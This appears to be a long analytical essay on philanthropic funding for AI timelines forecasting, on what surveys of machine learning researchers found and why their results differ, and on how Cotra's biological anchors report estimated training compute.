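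Some of the money went to forecasting in general. In forecasting tournaments, organizers ask many people the same questions, score the answers once the outcomes are known, and use the scores to decide whose forecasts to trust. The 2026 essay *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* puts total spending by effective altruist donors on forecasting near $100 million. That includes tens of millions for the Forecasting Research Institute, millions a year for the forecasting platform Metaculus, and millions for Sage, which builds forecasting tools.

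These are one critic's round numbers, but most of the money must have come from somewhere other than the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's table lists $1.58 million for the prediction market Manifold, $750,000 for Metaculus, $723,000 for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, $468,000 for Sage and $346,000 for a platform that collects predictions about social science, a total of about $3.9 million. Tallinn has given almost as much to the AI Futures Project alone, $3.3 million between 2024 and 2026, plus a $500,000 pledge conditional on the project raising money elsewhere.

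Open Philanthropy gave forecasting its own program in 2024. Berger (2025) explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Open Philanthropy's grantmakers already made and tracked predictions about their grants. Forecasting seemed especially useful for global catastrophic risks, where a funder may wait a long time for any other sign of progress. The program's early grants supported the wider forecasting field and projects within AI safety.

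The program, later called the Forecasting Fund, lasted about two years. By one outside tally, it granted $15.9 million in 2025. It was still growing in some areas that winter, when Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* (2025) advertised Coefficient Giving grants of $100,000 to $1 million for AI systems that improve forecasts, with a deadline of January 30, 2026. The fund closed on March 30, 2026. Coefficient Giving gave no reason in its notice, but wrote that it would continue to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI.

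This probably makes funding harder to get for general forecasting projects, which now compete with AI safety research for the same budget. It doesn't seem to have hurt work on the pace of AI progress, since Epoch received a $22.7 million grant less than seven months after the closure.

### The reports that no grant paid for

Open Philanthropy employed Joseph Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson when they wrote its reports on the brain's computation, biological anchors, semi-informative priors and explosive growth. Their salaries were not grants, so a total from the grants database leaves out spending on the forecasts that people argue about most.

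Open Philanthropy has not published the cost of its four in-house reports. An investigation usually took more than a year. Assuming each report took one person one to two years, at $200,000 a year for salary and overheads, the four cost roughly $0.8 million to $1.6 million in total. External reviewers and managers would add to this. On these assumptions, the in-house reports cost about as much as Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts in total.

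The researchers' time may have mattered more than the money. Open Philanthropy was short of people who could evaluate AI safety grants, and a year that Cotra spent on biological anchors could have gone to finding grantees instead.

### What share of AI risk money went to forecasting?

There is no reliable total against which to compare spending on timelines research. EA Crux Project's *Holden Karnofsky*, a machine-compiled profile, puts Open Philanthropy's total AI safety grants since 2014 at $336 million, including about $50 million in 2024. Both figures are rough, and the 2024 figure looks low because Berger reports about $25 million that year for benchmarks alone.

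Up to the end of 2024, Open Philanthropy had given AI Impacts $1.5 million and Epoch $13.2 million. Then:

$14.7 million ÷ $336 million = 4.4%

If the $336 million also covers 2025, Epoch's grants from that year should be counted too, which makes the share $23.3 million of $336 million, or 6.9%. For 2024 alone, the share is $4.1 million of $50 million, or about 8%. The data are better for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, and the share is similar. AI Impacts, Epoch and the AI Futures Project got $2.3 million of an expected $63.6 million, or 3.6%.

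The share was probably around 4% to 8%. Counting all of Epoch's work as forecasting makes this estimate too high, though leaving out staff time lowers it. The estimate also excludes general forecasting. It would be a mistake to divide the critic's $100 million by the same $336 million and get 30%, because the $100 million covers several donors and a lot of work that had nothing to do with AI.

The $14.7 million, 4.4% of the total, was worth spending if it made the other $321 million at least 4.6% more useful. In the two-project example from the previous section, choosing the right project when the chance of early arrival was 20% was worth 1.8 units instead of 1.6, a 12.5% improvement. To reach 4.6%, the research would need to prevent a mistake of that size on a little over a third of the $321 million, which is plausible but far from guaranteed.

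### Was the money well spent?

The most visible benefit is public data. Epoch's site had 987,000 active users in 2025, and its work appeared in publications by the Federal Reserve and the International Energy Agency. Ben Weinstein-Raun reanalyzed the 2023 survey for AI Impacts and released the code, so outsiders can check the headline results. No single company or donor has much reason to pay for data that everyone can use, which is a decent argument for philanthropic funding.

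Researchers can also build on each other's numbers more easily than Muehlhauser could in 2015. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, for example, told Epoch that its capabilities index supplied an estimate of recent software progress for the project's next forecasting model. But a mistake in a shared input can spread to every forecast that uses it.

Donors might also use AI timelines to manage their investments. If a foundation puts $100 million into AI companies and the shares rise fivefold, it has $400 million more to spend in the scenarios where AI is advancing fastest and safety work is most urgent. Epoch AI holds some semiconductor and AI stocks, partly for this reason. The strategy makes sense in theory, but it gives an organization that is supposed to judge AI progress impartially a financial interest in faster progress.

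#### Mechanize

Forecasts might also help the people building AI. A convincing case that AI will soon do most jobs could attract investors, and research into what is holding AI back can show developers what to fix.

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, who had co-founded Epoch three years earlier, announced Mechanize, a company that aimed to automate all work (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). Two Epoch colleagues, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, joined as co-founders. Mechanize planned to build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data for AI systems. Besiroglu estimated its potential market as total wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and over $60 trillion globally (Tech Edition, 2025). Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, praised the founders' work at Epoch but expected the new company to be "a huge loss for most humans".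 One of Epoch's directors jokingly called the episode "a comms crisis".

Some critics thought that people whose careers had benefited from AI safety money were obliged not to do this. Others blamed Epoch more directly, because it builds hard tests of AI ability, including a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for, and developers can use such tests as targets. Defenders said that safety donors had funded Epoch but never Mechanize, that Epoch had not clearly presented itself as a safety organization, and that Barnett had been open about his unusual views on AI risk.

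Epoch describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI is good for the world, and accepts that many of its projects may help to advance it. It chooses projects whose main purpose is to improve public understanding. A donor who wants more safety has to decide whether better public understanding is enough.

Mechanize shows that an organization studying AI progress can train people who then try to speed it up. It is weaker evidence that published forecasts attract competitors, because its founders were insiders who would have known where AI was heading even if Epoch had published nothing. Epoch's work for investors is more relevant evidence, since Sequoia Capital and Bridgewater have both paid for its research or advice, presumably because it helps them invest. But AI companies were earning tens of billions of dollars by 2025, so few investors needed a nonprofit's research to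 see that AI was promising. A persuasive forecast could have influenced investors much more in 2016.

Coefficient Giving continued to fund Epoch despite the episode, granting it $8.5 million in the same month as the announcement and three times as much since.

#### Has forecasting had too much money?

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, by a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, argues that forecasting is a tool without a clear problem to solve. After about $100 million in funding, its supporters should be able to point to important decisions that it clearly improved, as animal welfare donors can point to hens that no longer live in cages and global health donors to people who did not die of malaria. Donors who make risky bets in the hope of a few big successes also have to stop funding the bets that fail. The author suspects that funding continued because effective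 altruists enjoy forecasting, which lets them feel productive while playing a game.

In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute accepted some of this criticism, agreeing that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress and that the research had not yet found forecasters whom decision-makers should trust. But the chief executive said the institute had done commissioned research for Coefficient Giving's grantmaking, and that one of its tournaments had helped to inspire a call for better AI benchmarks. Participants in that tournament had predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top of most existing tests, and their disagreements about AI's impact did not depend on the scores. The chief executive argued that the fair comparison was with think tanks and data providers like Our World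 in Data, whose benefits are also hard to trace.

The benchmark example is the most useful part of the reply because it is tied to a specific decision. Open Philanthropy spent about $25 million on benchmarks in 2024, much of it probably through that call, so even a small improvement in how it spent the money could have justified a tournament. But the institute says that the tournament "partially inspired" the call, and it heard this from the funder. Most of its other examples, involving AI companies and national security officials, are confidential. That may be unavoidable, but outsiders can't give much credit for successes they can't examine. One reader pointed out that influence is only good if the advice is good, and thought the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk could have made AI companies' safety policies worse.

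The $100 million figure combines forecasting platforms with research on AI, which commenters on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program* had earlier discussed separately. One commenter thought that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants were worth much less than its AI safety grants, and that the platforms it funded had little to show for the money. The commenter excluded Epoch from this criticism, counting its work as AI research. Another commenter guessed that forecasting AI timelines had shifted more altruistic money than any other research in the preceding few years.

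Both commenters could be right. A platform with thousands of questions about elections and sports can be poor value even if a handful of reports on AI timelines were a bargain. But the claim about the reports is only a guess, and shifting a lot of money helps only if the money went somewhere better. One participant in *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin*, a discussion of whether forecasters should do direct work instead, argued that the answer depends on who uses the forecast. The Future Fund might have moved almost entirely into AI if it had become convinced that the risk was very high. The same forecast would have changed very little for a researcher who already worked on AI safety and planned to continue.

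## What have surveys of machine learning researchers found?

In the main surveys of researchers since 2012, the estimated date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has ranged from 2040 to 2061. But researchers who answered a very similar question, about when machines could do every occupation, gave dates after 2100.

### The survey Open Philanthropy had in 2016

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe a short questionnaire they emailed to four groups in 2012 and 2013. Open Philanthropy had no better survey when it made AI risk a priority.

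| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI researchers | 100 | 29 | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 |

Of the 170 replies, 115 came from people at conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted. Muehlhauser and Karnofsky excluded these groups and used the replies from the most-cited researchers, so the median of 2050 that Open Philanthropy used came from 29 people.

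Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, here meaning a machine that can do most human professions, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. They could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never". Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they perhaps should have defined "most", since a machine could do most of the professions on a list but not the jobs that most people have. They also left "never" answers out of the averages. Only 4% of respondents ticked "never" for the 50% date, but 16.5% did for the 90% date, so the published 90% dates are somewhat too early.

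Karnofsky cared more about the date researchers gave for a 10% chance than about the 2050 median. Among the most-cited researchers, the median answer for the 10% date was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within 20 years of 2016. The survey therefore supported his own estimate of at least a 10% chance within that period, but he gave the survey little weight.

He worried that the answers might be off the cuff, come from self-selected enthusiasts, and fail to account for the field's growth. As evidence of that growth, he listed six heavily funded AI labs started since 2010, including OpenAI, which had $1 billion in commitments. Averaging the answers was also a problem. If only a few approaches could lead to transformative AI, the people working on them may know the most about how quickly it will arrive, but an average gives their answers the same weight as everyone else's.

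The survey produced almost no evidence about self-selection. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three of them answered. The two from the most-cited group gave earlier dates than that group's average. This is the opposite of what Karnofsky feared, but two people are too few to settle the matter. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of the field, not to produce well-founded predictions.

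### The AI Impacts surveys

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, report a larger and better-designed survey. In 2016 they wrote to researchers whose papers had appeared the previous year at NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. They defined HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". They noted that this definition should produce later dates, all else being equal.

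A smaller group, chosen at random, answered a question about "full automation of labor" instead. Labor would count as fully automated when, for every occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, respondents to both questions were told to consider whether the technology was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is essential to the role.

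In 2022, AI Impacts repeated the survey with a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2021. In 2023, it wrote to researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and offered each respondent $50. Grace and colleagues later recalculated the results on a common basis, as shown below.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
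| Replies | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI barely moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released between those rounds. The 2023 round surveyed a wider pool of researchers, but this does not seem to explain the change, because the NIPS and ICML authors in that round answered very similarly to the other respondents.

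The dates for particular tasks changed much less. Both rounds covered 32 of the same tasks, including folding laundry and writing a bestseller. The date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do a task moved earlier by an average of one year, and for 11 tasks it moved later. Researchers had presumably changed their general sense of how fast AI was progressing more than their view of any single task.

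AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 researchers took part and that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The 2023 respondents had said 27 years, or about 2050. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

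### How do thousands of answers become one date?

Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a standard type of smooth curve, to these points to estimate the chance the respondent would give for arrival by any year. It then averages the curves year by year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

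The choice of average makes a difference, as an invented example with three respondents shows:

| Chance of arrival within | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent X | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| Respondent Y | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Respondent Z | 0% | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| Average | 23% | 44% | 62% | 78% |

Suppose three respondents' 50% dates are 10, 20 and 100 years away, and the average of their probability curves reaches 50% after about 27 years. The median of their dates is 20 years away and the mean is 43. All three figures are reasonable summaries of the same beliefs. Müller and Bostrom reported the median and mean of people's dates, which were 2050 and 2072 for the most-cited researchers, while AI Impacts averages the curves. Adamczewski points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that fitting the curves and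 combining them both require judgment calls.

Averaging also hides whether the early part of the curve comes from many researchers or a few. An average chance of 10% by 2027 could mean that every researcher gives it 10%, or that one in ten is certain and the rest think it impossible. The replies fell between these extremes, with a very wide spread. Respondents don't seem to have realized how much they disagreed, since only 10% of those who answered a question about it thought their view of the date differed "a lot" from the typical AI researcher's.

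### Why does it matter whether you ask for a year or a probability?

Half of the respondents in each AI Impacts survey give the years by which they think there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The other half give the chance of HLMI by fixed dates, which were 10, 20 and 40 years away in the 2023 survey. Someone with a settled forecast would give answers that fit the same probability curve in either format.

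In 2023, respondents who were asked to name years put the 50% date 17 years away, in about 2040, while those who were asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057. AI Impacts assigned the two wordings at random, so the gap probably doesn't reflect a difference in opinion between the groups. Earlier rounds showed the same pattern. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally.

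The wording of a question may suggest an answer. If someone asks you for the year by which HLMI is 90% likely, you have to assume there is such a year, and you will probably look for one that isn't absurdly far off. If they ask for the chance within ten years, you can just write down a small number.

This complicates the comparison with the earlier survey, because Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, the wording that produces earlier dates. Their median of 2050 would probably have been later if they had asked half of the researchers for probabilities instead. The 11-year gap between their median and the 2016 survey's 2061 could come from the 2016 survey's stricter definition, the wording, the method of averaging or a real difference in opinion, and there is no good way to tell how much each contributed.

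The effect is less of a problem when measuring changes over time. Researchers' forecasts did move earlier between 2022 and 2023, since even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years that AI Impacts found in 2022.

### Two milestones that sound alike

Respondents forecast that full automation of labor would come 77 years after HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years after it in 2022 and 69 years after it in 2023. These gaps are very odd because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it.

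AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent to one of the two questions, so the two groups should have had roughly the same beliefs on average, even though no individual respondent contradicted themselves.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have thought of occupations as involving more physical work than tasks do, or have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told not to.

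The order of the questions also differed. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think harder about the obstacles or focus on the single most difficult job. The most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, so many respondents apparently expected work like their own to be automated last.

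The 2016 survey contains a similar but smaller inconsistency. The combined forecast put HLMI 45 years away, but the median estimate for automating the job of AI researcher was 80 years among people who had been undergraduates in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America. These forecasts conflict because machines that could do every task better than people would also be better at AI research.

The most natural explanation is that most respondents had no settled forecast and made one up when they saw the question, which fits Karnofsky's complaint about off-the-cuff answers. It also means that the HLMI date gets the publicity because of a choice about which question to lead with. Grace, the surveys' lead author, acknowledged in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that the headline figure was biased because it left out the answers about full automation. Including them would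 have made the figure considerably later.

### Does a 15% response rate ruin the results?

Critics have argued that the 2023 survey's 15% response rate is too low to represent the field, particularly because the people who replied may be unusually interested in the subject. Some medical journals require a response rate of at least 60% to publish a survey.

AI Impacts replies that its response rate is normal for a survey of this size. In one review of 199 surveys, the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%.

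Other researchers have achieved higher response rates by recruiting in person. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) surveyed people approached at AI conferences in 2018, and 40% of those who gave an email address completed the survey. But this figure leaves out anyone who refused on the spot, so the true response rate was lower.

A low response rate isn't a bias in itself. For a simple average, the error is:

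error = share who did not reply × (average of non-respondents − average of respondents)

If non-respondents would have given dates ten years later than respondents on average, a 15% response rate makes the survey's average 8.5 years earlier than it would be if everyone had responded. A 60% response rate would still make it 4 years too early. If the two groups hold the same views, this error is zero at any response rate. Nobody knows whether they do, because nobody has the non-respondents' forecasts.

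There is indirect evidence on whether the survey mainly attracted people already interested in the topic. AI Impacts told invitees only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question finished, so few seem to have quit because the questions annoyed them. Only 7.6% said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, which rules out a sample made up mostly of enthusiasts.

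Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who replied and 589 who did not. People in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Similarly, non-respondents to the 2016 survey had 65% more citations on average and had been in the field for 2.5 years longer, differences that the paper calls small. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that respondents to a separate 2019 survey had also published less influential work and were more likely to be academics. So these surveys underrepresent senior researchers and company staff, who are probably closer to the most advanced systems.

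Differences in who replied don't seem to have distorted the dates much. Neither citations nor time in the field had a noticeable effect on the HLMI forecasts in 2016 or 2023. In 2023, people who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they were slightly less likely to reply. But if they made up 35% of the field and only 30% of the replies, correcting for this would make the average forecast about half a year earlier.

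The critics are right that this can't rule out a bias in opinions unrelated to age, job or region, but the bias would have to be large to matter as much as the other problems. For non-response to shift an average by 17 years, as much as switching the question from years to probabilities does, non-respondents would have to differ from respondents by 20 years on average. Even a 100% response rate would not have explained the 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation.

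### Are AI researchers experts on this question?

Someone can be skilled enough to publish at a leading machine learning conference without being able to predict where the field will be in 30 years. Grace and colleagues cite a long study by Philip Tetlock in which political experts made worse predictions than crude statistical extrapolation.

The regional differences cast doubt on the forecasts. In the 2016 survey, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years for HLMI, while those from North America gave 74. Both groups had published at the same conferences and presumably read many of the same papers. If the forecasts were based on technical knowledge, you would expect experience to matter a lot and country of education to matter very little, but the survey found the reverse.

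Respondents also spent little time on their forecasts. The 2023 survey took a median of about 16 minutes and covered the social effects of AI as well as its timing. Respondents to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) read in the introduction that many of the questions involved substantial uncertainties and that they should just give their "current best guesses".

Surveying researchers may still be useful because they know the technology, and because the average of many noisy guesses is often better than a single guess. Some technologies, such as computer hardware and solar power, have also improved regularly enough over long periods that people who follow the trends might be able to extend them. But averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person. If a question leads most people to answer too early or too late, the average will be off in the same direction,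 even with 2,000 respondents.

Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn’t a great guide*, report that Grace considers researchers' forecasts of AI timelines only weak evidence. In AI Impacts' later reply to critics, she calls them "rough estimates" and adds that policy decisions are bets on the future whether or not anyone writes down a forecast. She also thinks the surveys refuted a common claim that nobody working in AI was worried about it. Surveys are good evidence on that point because it concerns what researchers believe, not whether they are right.

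### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to get more considered answers by choosing its panel carefully and surveying the same people repeatedly. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first three rounds, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and all participants together wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers.

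The panel answered a question about AGI in a round from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

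The median expert gave a date of 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These dates are easy to misread, because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Both groups put the chance of this at 80%. For the experts, we can roughly remove the assumption by multiplying:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

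The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the published median. The date is approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

The panelists were predicting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, not when it would first exist. That avoids a dispute about who decides, but it could add some delay if panelists are slow to accept that a system qualifies.

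It is tempting to line up 2047 from the 2023 survey with 2047 and 2050 from the panel and conclude that the experts agree. But they were forecasting different things:

| Survey | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited researchers | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
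| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional, at up to five times the cost | about 2057 |

The panel's milestone looks easier than HLMI overall. It allows a much higher cost and leaves out physical work, and robots that can do every physical job better and more cheaply than people would be a huge further step. It is harder in other ways, since the system has to be on the market and beat very good professionals. The panel still gave a later date than the 2023 survey did, even though it answered two and a half years later, after rapid progress.

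Survey results must differ partly because of who gets asked. At the early extreme, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents to its open 2025 survey gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. These respondents probably already followed the subject closely, and many may have agreed with the project's views.

Spending longer on the questions doesn't guarantee better answers. The panel's median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that, soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a recent version of the problems. The institute concluded that the experts were substantially underestimating progress.

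### What can a funder do with this?

In the earlier example with a quick project and a slow one, a funder should choose the quick project if the chance of AI arriving within ten years is above about 17%. Drawing a straight line between the 10% and 50% dates in the 2023 survey gives a chance of about 22% for HLMI by 2033, which favors the quick project. The answers about full automation give a chance below 10%, which favors the slow one. Only the survey question differs between the two cases, so a funder whose decision is this close to the threshold shouldn't rely on a survey to make it.

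The 2026 panel's forecast doesn't settle the question for the funder. A 20% chance by 2039 implies roughly 15% within ten years, which is just under the threshold, and a small change to the definition could push it over.

Surveys are more useful for a decision that needs only a rough answer. Karnofsky wanted to know whether his estimate of at least a 10% chance within 20 years was reasonable. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years and roughly a 20% chance within 20. Respondents asked about full automation gave much later dates, but still put the chance at 10% within 20 years. A funder could fairly conclude that machine learning researchers did not regard Karnofsky's estimate as extreme, but not that it was right.

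The changes between survey rounds are probably more useful than the dates themselves. AI Impacts has kept its main questions almost identical, so if the wording leads respondents to give dates that are too late, it should do so in every round. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. This gave a funder still relying on the 2022 figures good reason to review its plans, but the funder would have needed another kind of forecast to decide what the new date should be.

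## How did the biological anchors report arrive at a date near 2050?

Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and how much a developer could afford in each future year. She then calculated the year by which a developer could probably afford enough, which was 2052. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), she rounded it to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

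People had compared computers with brains before the biological anchors report, and Muehlhauser reviewed some of these comparisons in 2015. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, her 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra said that those from the 1990s tended to give dates between 2010 and 2030, which she thought too early. A powerful enough computer still needs the right program. In machine learning, finding that program means training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system for a few seconds.

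Cotra counts computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Her method has four steps:

1. Estimate the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020.
2. Reduce that figure each year for algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance.
3. Project how many FLOP a developer could afford each year, from spending and hardware prices.
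4. For each year, read off the probability that the affordable amount is at least as large as the required amount.

The report forecasts when a single trained model would, if many copies were used, make the world economy grow about ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Cotra used this as a stand-in for transformative AI in general. Transformative AI could come earlier if several specialized systems together had the same effect, or later if developers could afford the computation but lacked the data.

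Cotra based her forecast on computation, which can be counted. She could have extended a trend in what AI systems can do instead, but people disagree about how to measure that. She had heard that AI had automated only 0.1% of jobs and so still had a thousand years to go, and also that it had mastered vision, movement, hearing and language and that combining them would take only a couple of years.

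### The six anchors

Nobody knew how much computation a transformative AI (TAI) model would need, so *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated it using six comparisons with biology. The table gives Cotra's weight for each comparison, the median requirement with 2020 methods, how quickly she expected that requirement to halve, and the largest reduction that better algorithms could bring by 2100.

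| Anchor | Weight | 2020 median, FLOP | Halving time | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
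| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| None of these is enough | 10% | – | – | – |

The values in the table are Cotra's own, and later summaries differ from them. Epoch AI gives the short-horizon anchor a weight of 15% and the long-horizon anchor 20%. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* counts five anchors and puts the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

Almost everything in the report starts from an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. Joseph Carlsmith's companion report gives a central estimate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each synapse fires about once a second, and Carlsmith estimated that each firing takes one to ten FLOP. Neurons may also do complicated things internally, but there are about a thousand times fewer of them, so they would account for most of the total only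 if each did more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse. Cotra called the brain estimate the most important number in the model, and the usual objection to it is that the brain must do more computation than it counts.

**Lifetime.** A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow into a fully productive adult. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000 because machines learn much less efficiently than children. OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 on roughly a hundred human lifetimes of reading, but GPT-3 was far less useful than a person at nearly every language-based job.

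Cotra then ruled out amounts of training compute that developers had already used. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million to train. If that much compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it. She set the probability below 10²³ FLOP to zero and reduced it between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions at larger amounts. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and moved its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

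The evolution anchor, the highest, is the computation done by all the nervous systems in our ancestry since the first animals with neurons. Cotra assumed the average ancestor was about as complicated as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, and about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP. She thought human engineers could improve on evolution fairly easily, for instance by using smaller populations or clearer tests of ability, but she did not lower the figure because she might also have undercounted.

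The genome anchor is based on the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes of information yet specifies a brain that learns. Under this anchor, a transformative model does as much computation per second as the neural network anchors require but has only about 750 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, so it needs less training data. Cotra doubted that researchers could design anything like this soon. If the idea worked, training a small network to learn new video games as fast as a person does should have cost only $2 million to $3 million in 2020, but researchers had tried similar things without much success.

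**Neural networks.** The remaining three anchors together carry 65% of the weight. They are based on a network like those of 2020, scaled up to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times the estimate for the brain. The factor of ten combines two adjustments. A transformative model might need only a tenth of the brain's power, since it needn't do everything a person does. But human designs are often about 100 times worse than natural ones, as with cameras and eyes. The network would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

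### What does horizon length do?

The three neural network anchors differ only in horizon length, which is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model gets feedback as soon as it predicts the next word. A model learning StarCraft might play for ten minutes before the game is won or lost. In evolution, an animal lives for years before it either reproduces or doesn't. Each prediction, game or lifetime counts as one data point.

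The formula for training computation is:

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

Cotra estimated the number of data points from the number of parameters, using the pattern in existing models. If P is the number of parameters, a model needs roughly 1,700 × P^0.8 data points. With 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, that is about 6.5 × 10¹⁴. The medium horizon runs from 17 minutes to 12 days, with a midpoint of about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds. Multiplying gives:

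10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

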